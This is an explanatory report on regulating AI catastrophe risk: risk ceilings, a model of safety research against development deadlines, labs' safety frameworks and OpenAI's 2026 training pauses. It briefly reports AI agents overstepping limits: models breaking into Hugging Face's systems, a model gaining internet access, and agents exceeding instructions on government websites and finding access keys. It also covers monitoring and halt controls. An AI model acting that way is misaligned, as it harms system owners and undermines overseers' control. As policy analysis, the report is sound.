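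To enforce the ceiling, the government would give several independent groups of assessors the same access to each company that its employees have. The assessors would estimate the risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would also need to agree on what counts as a takeover. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, might come long after anyone could intervene. An early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data center, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

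This method would let a company meet the limit in whatever way costs it least, such as switching to a less efficient but safer kind of AI. The company could also move quickly whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But nobody could verify the assessors' risk estimates. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk might also give companies little reason to do safety research whose benefits come years later.

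The AI Futures Project suggests starting with simpler rules, because inspectors can check compliance with them more easily than they can check a probability of catastrophe. The government could order a temporary pause, or require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could also bar companies from doing AI research with any model until about nine months after its training ended.

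### Can a lab keep both a ceiling and a deadline?

A strict ceiling on risk may require a long delay, which may let a rival take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. The model's deadline requires that no milestone arrive more than 12 months late. It applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake the lab at any of them.

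The danger has two sources. *State hazard*, h, is the monthly risk from operating a model at a given level of ability. *Step hazard*, k, is the risk from each step up to a stronger model. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

monthly risk = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Strictly, this is a hazard rate, which can be above 1. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk from the current model and every later one. As in Gan's other model, slower development lowers the total risk only if the lab learns enough about safety to offset the extra months of state hazard.

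#### The minimum that safety research has to achieve

Gan's numerical scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan treats the regulation that lowers the risk from 75% to 40% as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to have this effect, each month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later risk. The inputs are one group's judgements, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

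The scenario's ceiling on risk is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or a combined hazard rate of 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the hazard almost six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months: the 18 it would need at full speed, plus the 12 months of delay the deadline allows.

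If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the job would take over 34 months, and the lab would have to exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline. To meet both limits, productivity must be at least 17.2 / 30, or about 57%, of the assumed level. A different schedule can't lower this minimum, because the calculation already gives safety research all the computing power for the whole period.

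#### Learn first, then develop

A real lab also needs computing power to develop its AI. Gan proposes that the lab spend the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follow its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes an eighth. The lab can use the rest for more safety research.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results neither provide a plan that works nor rule one out. The cost falls on customers, who get no service until development is finished at month 30. The table compares this plan with full speed and with a cheaper version:

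| What the lab does | Productivity of safety research | Total risk of catastrophe | Loss of five-year service value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops at full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| Learns for 12 months, then puts all spare computing power into safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learns for 7.5 months, then also serves customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

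The loss looks small over five years because customers get the full service after development ends, when the AI is at its best and computing power is most plentiful. Over two years, they lose everything under the 12-month plan and about half under the cheaper one. A company that depends on its revenue might not survive either plan. The cheaper plan would also exceed the risk ceiling if safety research turned out even slightly less productive than assumed.

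The 12-month plan assumes that lessons from an early model will still apply to much stronger ones, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether they will. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of development, the plan needs safety research to be 7% more productive than assumed, so it fails even if the scenario's other inputs are right.

Part of the result still applies if 75% is far too high. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the minimum productivities stayed at 57% and 69%. They depend on the ratio of the final model's risk to the ceiling, so a fixed ceiling would be easier to meet if the starting risk were lower.

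#### How a monthly ceiling can allow a large total risk

A lab that stayed at the scenario's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. That is slightly higher than the chance from racing at full speed, where three-quarters of the risk comes in the last three months.

Gan also simulates a lab that develops normally until it reaches the ceiling and only then slows down and moves computing power into safety research. At the assumed level of productivity, this lab has a total risk of 64.5%, compared with 2% for the lab that learns for a year first. Both obey the same ceiling and finish within the deadline, so a regulator would need a limit on total risk, not just monthly risk, to distinguish them.

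If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the lab that waits until it reaches the ceiling needs 25 extra months. If racing would still carry a 75% risk, obeying the ceiling raises the total risk to 82%, because the lab spends many more months just below the limit. In another version, weaker research also makes racing more dangerous. The ceiling then lowers the total risk from 93.5% to 88%, but delays development by almost 33 months.

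Rules that fix how a lab uses its computing power have the opposite weakness, because they produce the same delay whatever happens but leave the risk uncertain. In the scenario, giving 25% of computing power to safety research and about 8% to development lowers the total risk to about 16%. If safety research achieves nothing, the same rule raises it to about 80%.

The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed split adds most of its time too early, when models are weak, and that a slowdown is worth more once smarter AIs can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, pausing early is better because the lessons make all later work safer. Pausing with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile about 16 months into the 18-month period, by a comparison much like Binder's stopping rule. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons were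 lost, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would be just after month 9. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well lessons carry over to stronger models, which researchers could try to measure.

The model assumes that the lab obeys and that the regulator can observe the risk. It includes the rival only as the source of the deadline.

### What companies have promised

Company policies mostly set limits on dangerous abilities, not on the probability of a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual pattern. A company lists abilities that worry it, such as helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. It then tests whether a model is close to having any of them and, if so, adds protection against theft and misuse.

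Such a threshold doesn't by itself determine how effective the safeguards must be. Suppose a model's abilities would create a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe without safeguards, and society accepts 0.1%. The safeguards then have to prevent 19 out of 20 catastrophes. Without an agreed limit like the 0.1%, nobody can say whether safeguards that prevent half of them are enough.

Twelve companies published frameworks of this kind after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, wants governments to require numerical estimates of risk. Before deploying an AI that was strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, a company would have to show that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level.

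OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds, the highest of which is Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This rating requires stronger safeguards, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the same approach to the catastrophic risks covered by Californian and European law. It can include models that only OpenAI's staff use when the danger is that the models might get around human oversight.

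In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called on Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of the policy and to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk. But it also described Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credited it with commitments to outside audits.

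The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", which are also descriptions of abilities. A model that reaches one might cause severe harm without extra protection.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work several times since July 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to test the safeguards.

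OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a sum. Its new monitoring also adds 20% overhead. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. As with a ceiling on risk, this rule means that staff don't have to argue about expense and delay while something may be going wrong.

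Another pause in both training and evaluation lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents, on September 25. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. One took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Others found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education but gathered only public information.

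OpenAI said it would resume after its September pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The cost of the pause isn't public. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports only that the company says the pause hurt it competitively.

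On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI expects rigorous safety cases to be harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

The August and September pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, compared with 7.5 to 12 months of learning in Gan's scenario. OpenAI also decided on them differently, stopping because particular safeguards had failed or looked too weak and resuming after strengthening them. It didn't say that the probability of an unrecoverable outcome had crossed a limit. Such pauses work well for dangers that are noticed in time, but a dangerous model that caused no incidents would not trigger one.

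Anthropic didn't follow. The company says its safeguards already prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### When a rival is less careful

Several of these commitments depend partly on what rival developers do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the existing danger. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the protections might depend on whether other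 companies did.

A company often adds substantial risk by launching its own AI, even when a rival's is more dangerous. Suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing an unrecoverable outcome, and a second company could launch one with a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, launching both raises the total from 10% to 14.5%. The second company adds 4.5 percentage points, almost the full 5 it would add if the rival didn't exist. Relaxing its safeguards can reduce the total only if its own AI would replace the rival's or protect people from it.

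The AI Futures Project would also let the United States raise its ceiling on risk if China sped up. This fits how it chose the number, since faster Chinese progress would reduce how much safety the United States could achieve without falling behind. But it means the ceiling would be highest when the race was most dangerous.

More recently, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt the same limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes a plan in which companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models passed an agreed threshold. The thresholds would limit how far AI could exceed human abilities, and would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed a threshold for this check or requirements for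 passing it.
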